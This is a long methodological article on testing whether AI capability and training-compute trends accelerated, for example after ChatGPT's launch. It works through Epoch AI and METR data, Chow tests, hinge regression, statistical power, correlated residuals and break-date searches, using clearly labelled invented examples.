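In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the 13 reasoning models and the 10 non-reasoning models that had set ECI records within their own group. Scores rose by 14 points a year for the reasoning models and by 6 for the non-reasoning models.

Reasoning models started ahead of other models. When OpenAI released the first two on 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. The gap of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The two lines meet if extended back to early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out. A kinked line cannot jump, so when it is fitted to a jump followed by a steeper slope, it tends to bend too early. This may partly explain why Epoch's earlier kink fit placed the bend in April 2024.

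The slope of 6.4 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The other nine non-reasoning records all fall between February 2024 and February 2025, when the record rose from 126.5 to 137.6. Without GPT-4, the same regression gives 10.8 points a year. GPT-4's score may be too high, since its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, but a score at the bottom of that interval would raise the slope only to 8.8, still below 10.8. Non-reasoning models therefore seem to have improved faster in 2024 too, and the switch to reasoning models explains only part of the bend.

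The boundary between the groups is also unclear. In its April 2026 comparison of curves, Epoch AI noted that within the same few months, models began to write out their reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning (training by reward) after the initial training, and models used more compute to answer each question. For the September fit, Epoch counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. This choice matters less than GPT-4 does. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, four months before a separate "Thinking" version, and adding the original to the non-reasoning records raises their slope only from 6.4 to 7.0.

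### Does a switch count as acceleration?

A bend caused by a changing mix of models still matters if the question is how fast the best available model improves. Someone planning for the AI of two years from now needs the slope of the frontier, whatever kind of model sets it, and should start from 14 points a year rather than 6.

A bend caused by a switch from one kind of model to another does not show that developers got faster at improving either kind. The switch can happen once and leave both kinds on straight lines, so it is no reason to expect the trend to keep steepening. It also affects what an analyst can attribute to ChatGPT, which came out 21 months before the first reasoning models. From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI record rose by an average of 11.2 points a year. That average matches neither of Epoch's two lines, and an analyst who used it as the slope "after ChatGPT"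 would attribute the effect of reasoning models to ChatGPT's launch.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, develop the second view. They model the time horizon h of a reasoning model released on date d as

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. For other models the term with r drops out. Both b and r follow S-shaped curves that eventually level off. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so the slopes of the two parts add up. A new ability can bend the trend upward, or it can keep the trend straight while the old ability levels off. A straight trend is therefore no proof that nothing changed underneath.

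When fitted to 15 record-setting models from METR's data, the base curve starts to level off (its inflection point) in November 2024, and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Between those dates, gains in reasoning keep the overall horizon growing. Ge and colleagues conclude that progress could level off unless another breakthrough arrives. They offer this as a plausible alternative to steady exponential growth and acknowledge that they tested the fit only on the data used to make it.

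Later models have already exceeded the ceiling implied by the simpler version, a single S-curve with its inflection in June 2025. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. The record models on either side of that date, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had horizons of 91 and 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes. Lewis cites a horizon of 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The two-curve version allows longer growth, but the ECI record was still on its 14-point line in June 2026.

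An analyst can avoid most of the dispute by reporting the frontier's slope alongside each group's slope and saying which slope "acceleration" refers to.

### Missing and imputed compute

The developers of the largest models often do not publish their training compute. In December 2025 Epoch AI released a copy of METR's results that lists 33 models, with training compute where Epoch had a figure. All seven models from Chinese developers have a compute figure, but 18 of the 25 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not. The largest of the seven Chinese figures is 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, little more than a third of the estimate for GPT-4. If smaller models with known compute replace larger ones whose compute is unknown, the estimated slope after 2022 is too low, which could hide a real speed-up.

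Outside estimates fill some gaps but can differ widely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people put one xAI training run at 10²⁷ FLOP, a figure the article calls dubious, while others put the run closer to 10²⁶. If training compute grows 4x per year, that tenfold difference equals 20 months of growth.

Missing compute figures can also be estimated from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes fitting an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known. Epoch then uses the curves to find how much compute a typical model would need to match the scores of the model being estimated. In a study of Chinese and other AI models, Epoch used this method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and described the results as more speculative than most of its estimates.

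This method can push the slope after 2022 upward. If better training methods produce higher scores from the same compute, the curves overestimate the compute used by new models. Epoch reduces this problem for leading 2024 models by fitting the curves only to models that use compute at least about as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family. A bend in benchmark scores will also carry over into compute estimated from those scores, so the two series no longer provide separate evidence.

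Analysts can check the effect of imputed values by dropping them and refitting the trend. Epoch's database identifies these values in a field for the estimation method. But dropping them reopens the gaps at the top of the series, which lowers the slope. A speed-up is more convincing if it appears both with and without the imputed values than if it appears only with them.

### Late entries and release dates

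Databases also change after an analysis is finished. Small notable models may be added late, partly because some qualify only after passing 1,000 citations. Their absence from an analysis done in 2023 or 2024 would have exaggerated growth after ChatGPT. For a top-10 series, the risk is instead that growth is understated, because only the late addition of a large model changes the series much.

Definitions can change too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch clarified the rule for its frontier label in May 2025. Rerunning the same analysis over the same dates on an older version of the database can show whether such changes affect the trend. A rough comparison suggests that the trend for notable models as a whole is fairly stable. Epoch estimated growth of 4.4x per year from 98 models in 2022, and 4.1x in 2024 with about three times as many estimates and two more years of data.

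A model's ECI score also changes between versions of the index. Between December 2025 and September 2026, Meta's LLaMA-7B rose from 91.4 to 96.0 and Cerebras-GPT-13B from 72.9 to 82.3, while GPT-4 rose by only 0.4. If the weak models from before 2023 rose similarly, the early slope would flatten and any later speed-up would look larger.

Even a correct release date comes months after training. A constant delay shifts the whole series without changing its slope, but a growing delay makes growth look slower. Suppose compute grows 4x per year by training date and the delay lengthens from 6 months to 12 over two years of training. The models from those two years are then released over two and a half years, so compute appears to grow 3.0x per year. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so the time between planning a model and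 releasing it has probably grown. If competition after ChatGPT made companies release finished models sooner, growth would have looked faster in 2023.

The delay also means that a model released after ChatGPT may have been budgeted before it. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT's launch, too soon for the launch to have determined how much compute OpenAI used for it. A test of whether ChatGPT changed compute budgets should therefore be repeated with a break date 6 to 12 months after the launch.

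A single wrong date can create a bend. In METR's original data, GPT-3 has a horizon of 0.15 minutes, the stand-in for GPT-3.5 has 0.60, and GPT-4 has 5.4. Ge and colleagues' table dates the stand-in to March 2022, so the horizon grows about 2.2x per year up to GPT-3.5 and then 9x over the next year, during which ChatGPT launched. Epoch's copy dates the stand-in to September 2023, after GPT-4, so it no longer sets a record and drops out of the series of record-setting models. The horizon then grows 3.6x per year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with no bend.

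### Measurement error that changes over time

ECI scores are least certain at the start of the series. For its December 2025 analysis, Epoch accepted models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark results, although those at the frontier had at least four. Meta's small OPT-1.3B, from May 2022, has a score of 50 with an interval of 10 to 119. Epoch normally leaves these years out of the index because such noisy estimates could mislead readers, as it explains in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*.

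Time horizon estimates are least certain for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes. The upper bound is 11 times the lower bound, compared with 3.6 times for o3, which was released seven months earlier. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in a test, there are few failures from which to estimate its limits.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how the precision of an ECI estimate depends on the benchmark score. On an S-shaped curve, the rate at which the score changes with ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. This product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.048 at 95%, so the same noise in the score causes about five times as much error in the ability estimate at 95%. In the post's example, a score of 50% on a hard set of mathematics problems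 gives an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% gives 176 ± 4.

In a record series, large errors in scores at either the start or the end can produce a false speed-up. Models whose scores are too high by luck are more likely to set records, and larger errors strengthen this effect. Large errors at the start raise the early records and flatten the early slope, while large errors at the end raise the latest records and steepen the final slope.

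The check is to weight by precision. Epoch's April 2026 fits gave every point the same weight. An alternative is

w = 1 / (s² + τ²)

where s is the standard error of a model's score and τ is the typical distance of models from the line when measurement is perfect. With τ = 0, o3 would count about 30 times as much as DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, and the fit would almost ignore the years before ChatGPT. With τ = 2 ECI points, o3 counts about 11 times as much. The weights should come from the same version of the index as the scores. In November 2026 Epoch moved the ECI to a new statistical model that, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

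### One artefact in two indices

Epoch's December 2025 analysis found that growth in the ECI sped up by about 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. Although the two measures are built differently and so seem to confirm each other, Lewis objects that one artefact could have bent both trends, because the tests changed as models improved.

The ECI predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

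score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its discrimination, or how steeply scores rise with capability. Many new benchmarks from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and reasoning in several steps, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. The ECI's formula allows for such differences, but it corrects for them properly only if every benchmark follows the same S-shape apart from its position and steepness. Lewis doubts that they do.

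METR's original task set also combines different collections. The easiest quarter consists mainly of very short software tasks, and most of the rest come from a separate collection of longer ones. Long tasks may show larger differences between models because a model must get many steps right in a row. If its success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%. Steady improvement could therefore appear to speed up once models reach the longer tasks.

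Lewis considers the evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if models really did improve faster while benchmarks became more discriminating. WeirdML V2, the index that showed no acceleration, also has two possible explanations. Lewis points to its low discrimination, while Epoch points to its limit of five attempts and lack of outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. The rise of non-reasoning models in 2024 is also inconclusive, because their ECI scores depend partly on the newer benchmarks. The objection is strong enough that the two indices should not count as independent confirmations of the bend, but it does not show that the bend is false.

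An analyst can check for this artefact by refitting the ECI using only benchmarks from before 2024, or only those with similar discrimination, and by refitting the time horizon using only the longer tasks. If the bend remains, that is evidence against the artefact. Its disappearance is harder to interpret, because each refit discards data and adds noise, which may simply make the bend too hard to detect.

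## Testing for a change at a date fixed in advance

The simplest test for a break uses a single date, which the analyst chooses before looking at the trend around it. Because there is only one test, a 5% significance level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the trend is straight and the test's assumptions hold. If the analyst picks the date because the chart seems to bend there, the false alarm rate is no longer guaranteed to be 5%.

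The date has to come from outside the series. *Topological Signatures of Imperial Stress* (2026), a study of trade in the Roman Mediterranean, took its break dates from the historical record. One was 260 CE, the peak of the Crisis of the Third Century. For AI, the date might be that of a product launch or the publication of a new technique.

For a break around 2022, the date to test depends on the claim. ChatGPT's launch date, 30 November 2022, suits the popular claim that progress sped up "after ChatGPT". The claim that the launch led developers to spend more on training requires a date 6 to 12 months later, such as 30 November 2023. An analyst who declares both dates in advance can test both, but each result should then reach the 2.5% level to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.

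### The Chow test

The standard test for a known date comes from Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, which asks whether new observations belong to the same regression as the old ones. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the points before and after the date, and compares how well they fit:

F = [(RSS_all − RSS_before − RSS_after) / k] / [(RSS_before + RSS_after) / (n − 2k)]

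RSS is the sum of squared residuals, n is the number of points, and k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is 2 (a level and a slope). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F compares the improvement per extra coefficient (the numerator) with the scatter that remains (the denominator). If the trend is straight, F should be around 1.

Four years have now passed since ChatGPT's launch, so a yearly series centred on it has nine points. The values below are invented.

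| Late November | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log₁₀ of compute (FLOP) | 21.8 | 21.9 | 22.9 | 23.6 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 27.5 |

1. One line through all nine points has a slope of 0.70, or growth of 5.0x per year, and an RSS of 0.880.
2. A line through 2018 to 2021 has a slope of 0.64 (4.4x per year) and an RSS of 0.162.
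3. A line through 2022 to 2026 has a slope of 0.85 (7.1x per year) and an RSS of 0.443.
4. F = [(0.880 − 0.162 − 0.443) / 2] / [(0.162 + 0.443) / 5] = 0.1375 / 0.121 = 1.14.

With 2 and 5 degrees of freedom, F has to exceed 5.79 to be significant at 5%. Here the p-value is 0.39, so a straight trend with this much scatter would produce an F at least this large about two times in five, even though growth of 4.4x followed by 7.1x would look like a clear acceleration on a chart.

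Some software makes the same comparison with a single regression that includes extra terms set to zero before the break. Stata's *estat sbknown* uses this method, according to its manual, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, which is accurate only for long series. With nine points, the chi-squared cutoff corresponds to an F of about 3.0, and the test would wrongly find a break in a straight trend 14% of the time. An analyst with a short series should use the F cutoff instead.

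Chow also covered the case where the new period has too few points for a line of its own. The test then compares the RSS of a line through all the points with the RSS of the old line alone:

F = [(RSS_all − RSS_before) / m] / [RSS_before / (n₁ − k)]

Here m is the number of new points and n₁ is the number of old ones. With a single new model, the test amounts to checking whether that model falls outside the range the old trend predicts. A significant result shows that the new model is unusual under the old trend, but one point cannot show whether the level or the slope changed.

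### Hinge regression

The Chow test detects a jump, a change of slope or a mixture of the two. Most claims about acceleration are narrower and say that the growth rate changed. For these, the kink model is a better match:

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − T)

This is the earlier equation with its last term written as a hinge, max(0, t − T), which is zero until the break date T. The change in slope is still c, and the test is whether c differs from zero.

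On the invented series, the hinge regression gives growth of 3.8x per year before the launch and 6.7x after it. The estimate of c is 0.249 orders of magnitude per year, with a standard error of 0.166. That is 1.50 standard errors from zero, and the p-value is 0.18. The p-value is lower than in the Chow test because the hinge adds one coefficient to the straight line and the Chow test adds two.

The hinge regression is the right choice for claims about pace, for example that developers began to raise their budgets faster. It could miss even a large one-off gain, because a jump in the middle of the series has little effect on c. The Chow test suits claims that allow for a jump, such as claims about the arrival of a new kind of model.

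A significant c would not show that the change happened at T. If the growth rate in the nine-point series actually changed in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, a hinge at the launch would still pick up 86% of the change on average. The choice between these dates therefore affects the result less than one might expect, but the data can hardly be used to distinguish them. A later jump in compute can also look like a change in growth rate. If compute grew 4x per year throughout but jumped threefold in late 2024, a hinge in November 2022 would show growth rising afterwards by about 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, or from 4x to 5.6x if the earlier slope were unaffected.

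A break test can also give a significant result when the trend is a smooth curve with no break. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that if the true trend is a curve such as a quadratic, a break test will almost certainly reject the straight line once the series is long enough.

One safeguard is to repeat the test at dates when nothing relevant happened. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) did this with a model of how AI innovation and public response affect each other. It tested each month of 2022 as a possible break date, including eight "placebo" months without a major AI milestone. The month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th of 12, and a placebo month, February, ranked first. Even if a test of the launch month alone had suggested a break, the placebo results would have shown that this was weak evidence.

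### How large a change nine points can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a change of a given size. For a hinge regression, the analyst can calculate power before collecting any data, using the dates of the points and their typical scatter. This example uses the same nine yearly dates and assumes that models scatter around the trend by a factor of two, or 0.30 orders of magnitude.

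The standard error of c is

SE(c) = s / √R

where s is the scatter and R measures how far the hinge term is from a straight line. This matters because the regression already contains a straight line, and only the part of the hinge that a straight line cannot imitate helps to estimate c. At the nine dates, the hinge term is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The straight line closest to these values is 1.11 + 0.5t, with t in years from the break. It misses them by 0.89, 0.39, −0.11, −0.61, −1.11, −0.61, −0.11, 0.39 and 0.89. The squares of these gaps add up to R = 3.89, so

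SE(c) = 0.30 / √3.89 = 0.152

or about 0.15 orders of magnitude per year. The standard error of a single slope through the same nine points would be 0.039. A change of slope is therefore about four times as hard to measure as the slope itself.

The regression estimates three coefficients from nine points, which leaves six degrees of freedom. To be significant at the 5% level, the estimated change in slope must be at least 2.45 standard errors from zero, or 2.45 × 0.152 = 0.372. If growth before the break was 4x per year, a slope of 0.602, the slope after it has to reach 0.602 + 0.372 = 0.974, or 9.4x per year.

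A true change of exactly that size would reach significance about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change has to be about 3.37 standard errors, or 0.513. The slope after the break would then be 1.115, or growth of 13x per year.

Smaller changes are easy to miss. If growth doubled from 4x to 8x per year, the test would detect it 38% of the time. If growth rose from 4x to 5x, the chance would be about 8%, hardly more than the 5% rate of false alarms. When a test this weak does give a significant result, the estimate is usually far too large. If growth rose to 5x, the estimate would typically have to be 9x or more to be significant.

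An analyst who is testing only for a speed-up can use a one-sided test, which lowers the threshold from 9.4x to 7.9x. The analyst also has to make that choice before looking at the data.

The table shows how the design of the series changes these figures. Growth before the break is 4x per year in every row.

| Series | Standard error of c | Growth needed for 5% significance | Growth needed for an 80% chance of detection |
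|---|---|---|---|
| Nine yearly points, break in the middle | 0.15 | 9.4x | 13x |
| The same, break two years before the last point | 0.21 | 13x | 21x |
| Ten models at each of the nine dates | 0.048 | 5.0x | 5.5x |
| Nine yearly points, scatter of 12% instead of a factor of two | 0.025 | 4.6x | 4.9x |

Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, found the same pattern in simulated health studies with 10 to 100 time points. An effect had to be larger to be detected if the series was shorter or the break came before or after the midpoint. This is a particular problem for claims about recent acceleration, because the break is close to the end of the series.

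*The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses from school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, concludes, however, that such designs can work well even with few time points. The last row of the table shows that nine points are enough if each lies very close to the trend, but individual AI models rarely lie that close. The approach in the third row is more realistic for AI data, although it assumes that the ninety models are independent of each other.

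A short AI series can still reveal a very large break. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how much computing time AI models need, compared with human experts, to get equally good results from machine-learning experiments. The models' advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. Annual growth therefore rose from 1.8x to 16x, a change in slope of 0.95, which is far more than the 0.51 in the nine-point example. Even so, the 95% interval for the later doubling time is wide, at 1.7 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to growth of 5.3x to 133x per year. The models' final scores in the same experiments, which don't account for computing time, showed no acceleration.

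### What a finding of no break means

In the nine-point example, a finding of "no significant break" is compatible with steady growth, a large speed-up or a large slowdown. If an analyst reports only the p-value, readers cannot tell which of these the data rule out.

The same problem affects Epoch AI's estimate of 4.4x annual growth for notable models since its previous update in February 2022. Epoch took this as a sign that the trend had held, but the 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x includes both half the long-run rate (about 2x) and double it (about 8x). If we treat the long-run slope as exactly known, the interval is consistent with a change in slope of between −0.44 and +0.46 orders of magnitude per year. Epoch said it could not rule out an acceleration.

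The interval does exclude a doubling of the slope on a log scale, which would mean growth of 4.1² = 17x per year. An analyst who writes that "growth doubled" should therefore say whether the yearly factor or the slope doubled. The date came from Epoch's publication schedule and precedes ChatGPT's launch by nine months, so the estimate is not a direct test of the launch's effect.

The most useful result to report is the range of slope changes consistent with the data. In the invented series, the 95% interval for c runs from −0.16 to +0.65. Converted from logs, growth after the launch was between 0.7 and 4.5 times the earlier rate, with a best estimate of 1.8 times. A reader can compare this range with the change that would matter for a decision. If a 50% rise in growth would make a forecast seriously wrong, the invented series cannot support a claim that growth was steady, because a 50% rise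 is well inside the interval. The whole interval would have to lie below a 50% rise to support that claim.

### Detecting simulated accelerations

An analyst can also measure power by simulating data with a known acceleration and counting how often a method detects it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* for the statistical method behind the ECI.

Ho and colleagues started with capability that rose by 0.55 units a year, the rate they had measured for real frontier models on the method's original scale. At a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, they multiplied the rate by two, four or eight, either for all models or for only some. Benchmarks became harder at a constant rate throughout. A typical setup had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They discarded scores too close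 to 0% or 100% to be informative.

The detection method used only the benchmark scores. It estimated each model's capability from them, focused on the frontier models and fitted a line with one kink. If the slope after the kink exceeded the slope before it by a large enough factor, the method flagged an acceleration. It chose the date of the kink to fit the data, which makes false alarms more likely than fixing the date in advance would.

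With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which was 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half to four times the baseline level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

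In simulated data with a constant rate of progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. In its public summary, Epoch AI says the method can "reliably" detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but leaves out these false alarms. A detection time means little without the false-alarm rate, since a method that always reported an acceleration would detect every real one immediately. If a real acceleration were under way in one period out of ten and the method never missed one, a false-alarm rate of 38% would mean that only about 23% of its alarms were real.

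The simulated data were also more favourable than most real series. They contained around 60 models a year, and in the example Ho and colleagues give, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about one month of progress. By comparison, when training compute grows 4x per year, a twofold scatter equals six months of growth.

Ho and colleagues applied the method to real models and found the same April 2024 kink as Epoch's ECI analysis. The later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of their twofold threshold. They describe the method as fairly ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation, and its false-alarm rate is too high for it to confirm one.

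### Residuals that move together

The calculations for nine points assume that the residuals are independent, meaning that a model far above the line does not make the next one more or less likely to be above it. The residuals in frontier series are not independent, partly because of how analysts select the models.

Because each record must beat the last, the residuals e₁ and e₂ of two successive records, released at times t₁ and t₂, must satisfy

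e₂ > e₁ − b(t₂ − t₁)

where b is the slope of the trend. With growth of 4x per year, b is 0.60. If one record lies a full order of magnitude above the line and the next comes three months later, the next must lie at least 0.85 above it. A residual can rise suddenly but can fall only as fast as the trend catches up, so high residuals come in runs.

A running top N has a weaker form of the same problem. After several unusually large models, later models must be larger to qualify, so those that do tend to lie above the trend line too. Models released around the same time also share chips and training methods, and some are successive versions of one system. These similarities would correlate their residuals under any selection rule.

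Correlation between neighbouring residuals makes the reported uncertainty too small in two ways. A run of high points can look like a change of slope, so the estimate of c varies more than the formula implies. The fitted line also bends to follow the run, which makes the remaining scatter look smaller than it is. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 in the nine-point example and fades with distance, the true uncertainty of c is about 1.5 times the reported standard error, and a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of roughly one in six.

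In *Statistical Analysis and Forecasting of Economic Structural Change* (ed. Hackl, 1989), Walter Krämer examined how correlated errors affect the Chow test. For some regressions without an intercept, strong correlation pushes the false-alarm rate to 100%. Trend lines for AI data have an intercept, but in a 20-point example with an intercept, strong positive correlation still raised the rate well above 5%. Krämer concluded that the test is trustworthy only when there is reason to believe the errors are independent.

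Residuals can also scatter more in some periods than in others. In a record series, the scatter tends to shrink as more developers compete, because the largest of many values varies less than the largest of a few. For normally distributed values, the standard deviation of the largest of 10 is 0.59 times that of a single value, and the standard deviation of the largest of 100 is 0.43 times that of a single value. A running top N has extra scatter at the start, when small models still qualify.

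The danger is greatest when the noisier period also has fewer models. Suppose a series has four yearly models before a break, with a scatter of 0.6 orders of magnitude, and sixteen quarterly models after it, with a scatter of 0.2. If the analyst fits a separate line to each period, the usual formula pools the scatter and gives a standard error of 0.14 for the change in slope. The correct value is 0.27, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the four early models. The analyst can estimate the scatter separately for each period, but an estimate from four models is very rough.

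### Why the usual corrections fail

*In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) compares the most common corrections for correlated residuals. The Prais-Winsten method estimates the correlation ρ between neighbouring residuals. It then subtracts ρ times the previous value from each value in the series, does the same to the explanatory variables and refits the line. If the estimate of ρ is right and correlation fades steadily with distance, the new residuals are independent. The Newey-West method keeps the original line and recalculates only its standard errors, using the correlations observed among the residuals.

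These corrections can change a conclusion. Bottomley and colleagues analysed 155 months of data on childhood pneumonia in Kenya, before and after the introduction of a vaccine. Using ordinary regression, they estimated that the vaccine reduced severe cases by 27%, with an interval of 11.5% to 39.8%. The Prais-Winsten estimate was nearly the same, at 26.4%, but its interval ran from −2.2% to 47.0%, which includes zero.

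With a few dozen points or fewer, the methods have too little data to estimate the correlation. In the nine-point example, if the true correlation is 0.5, the residuals of the fitted line have a correlation of about −0.2 on average, because the line has absorbed most of the runs. A correction based on that figure would narrow an interval that is already too narrow.

The most detailed evidence comes from a simulation study by Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*. They simulated 800 scenarios 10,000 times each, using series of 6 to 100 points with a known break date. In short series, every method underestimated the correlation between successive points, and most 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In series with fewer than 12 points, ordinary regression with no correction for this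 correlation had the best coverage, even when the true correlation was high.

Testing for correlation first does not help either. The widely used Durbin-Watson test never detected the correlation in series of fewer than 12 points and was inconclusive more than 75% of the time. With 24 points and a very strong correlation of 0.8, the test detected it in only 26% of simulations. Turner and colleagues also applied the methods to 34 months of hospital infection data, and the p-value for a jump ranged from 0.002 to 0.095 depending on the method.

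These methods and simulations also assume equally spaced observations, but AI models come out at irregular intervals. Two models released a week apart probably have more in common than two released a year apart, yet a single correlation between neighbouring models treats both pairs alike.

For a series of about a dozen models, it is better to use ordinary regression with the correct t or F cutoff and then show how the interval would widen under several assumed correlations. For the invented series, a correlation of 0.5 would make the interval for c about 1.5 times as wide, so growth after ChatGPT's launch could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 7 times the earlier rate.

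## Searching the data for the date of a break

Often an analyst suspects from a chart that progress sped up but has no date in mind beforehand. The analyst can then try every possible date and keep the one that fits best. This is easy, but it is harder to judge whether the best date improves the fit by more than chance alone would, and to estimate how far off that date might be.

### Trying every date

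A search for a kink has four steps:

1. List the candidate dates, leaving out those close to either end of the series.
2. At each candidate T, fit y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − T).
3. Note the residual sum of squares (RSS) and the F-statistic against a straight line.
4. Keep the date with the lowest RSS, which is also the date with the highest F.

A search for a jump works the same way but fits two separate lines. It needs only one candidate date for each gap between successive models, because moving the date within a gap leaves the same models on each side. A kink can fall anywhere within a gap, because the two lines must meet at T and moving T changes the fit.

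On the invented series of nine yearly compute values, a search over the observation dates gives these results:

| Kink in late November | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.95 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 1.20 | 2.34 | 3.96 |

None of these reaches 5.99, the 5% threshold for a single date, so the series contains no good evidence of a kink at any date. The best date also depends on which candidates are allowed. It is late 2022 if each side must have at least three values, late 2024 if the minimum is two, and late 2025 if the minimum is one. In the last case, growth appears to jump from 4.5x to 25x per year because of a single high value in 2026.

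*Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) recommends leaving the first and last 15% of the observations out of the search. For a series of 17 models, that means about three at each end, so the search cannot find a very recent break, which is often the kind people most want to know about.

Trying every date is quick when the series is short. For longer series, or for several kinks at once, many analysts use the R package that Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, describes. Its method starts from a guess at T and adds one more term to the regression, −g · S, where S is 0 before T and 1 afterwards. If the guess is right, the two lines already meet and g is close to zero. If it is wrong, the lines leave a gap, and the size of the gap shows how far to move the date:

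new T = old T + g / c

The procedure repeats until the gap closes. It can settle on a date that fits better than nearby dates but is not the best overall, so the analyst should start it from several guesses. With a dozen or two models, trying every date is safer.

### Why the best date's p-value is too small

The ordinary p-value for a kink applies to one particular date. After a search across several dates, the p-value should be the probability that a straight trend would produce an F at least as large as the one observed at any of them. This probability is higher than the ordinary p-value because each extra date gives the noise another chance to look like a kink.

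More fundamentally, the usual theory fails because a standard test assumes that every quantity in the model has a true value, whether or not the hypothesis holds. If the slopes before and after are equal, the breakpoint does not exist, as Muggeo (2012) explained to a user in *Interpretation of davies.test() in segmented package*. The estimate then has no true date to settle around, so it falls wherever the noise happens to bend most.

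*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) shows how much a search for the break date can overstate the evidence for a break. Christiano computed an F-statistic for a break in the level and slope of the US output trend at each of 154 dates between 1949 and 1987. The largest was 6.14, in early 1950, which would have a p-value of 0.003 if the date had been chosen in advance. He then generated 1,000 artificial series with an unbroken trend and ran the same search on each. More than 40% produced an F larger than 6.14. After a search, F had to exceed 10.2 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 3.1 in the standard tables.

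An analyst who searched these artificial series using the standard tables would have found a "significant" break in 98% of them. Some of these false alarms came from the persistence of GNP rather than the search, since a high quarter tends to follow another high quarter. When Christiano corrected the thresholds for persistence but not for the search, the false alarm rate was still at least 65%. Restricting the search to the six years from 1973 to 1978 reduced it to around 20%.

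Testing a single date can cause the same problem as a computer search if someone who had already looked at the whole series suggested the date. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists say they "know" it slowed growth, but only because they saw growth slow afterwards, so they cannot test 1974 as if they had chosen it without seeing the data. Christiano found the same problem with a break in the second quarter of 1973. Its ordinary p-value, which assumes the date was chosen in advance, was 4.5%. The p-value rose to between 40% and 60% if economists had picked the date from the six years around the oil shock, and to between 60% and 75% if they had picked it from the whole decade.

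Using the launch of ChatGPT as the break date has the same weakness. The date comes from outside the series, but many people who propose it have seen charts that seem to bend around then. An analyst who uses the fixed-date test should be able to argue that the launch would have been the obvious date to test even if the charts had looked straight.

### Thresholds for the largest F

Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 that analysts compute the statistic at every possible date and test the largest, now called sup-F. Hansen's 1992 paper explains that few people used the idea at first, because nobody knew how large sup-F tends to be when there is no break. Donald Andrews worked this out in a paper of 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives more accurate thresholds, from ten times as many simulations. Converted to the scale of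 an F-statistic, the 5% thresholds are:

| Share of the series left out at each end | One coefficient changes | Two coefficients change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a single date in the middle) | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 25% | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| 15% | 8.7 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 9.7 | 6.4 |

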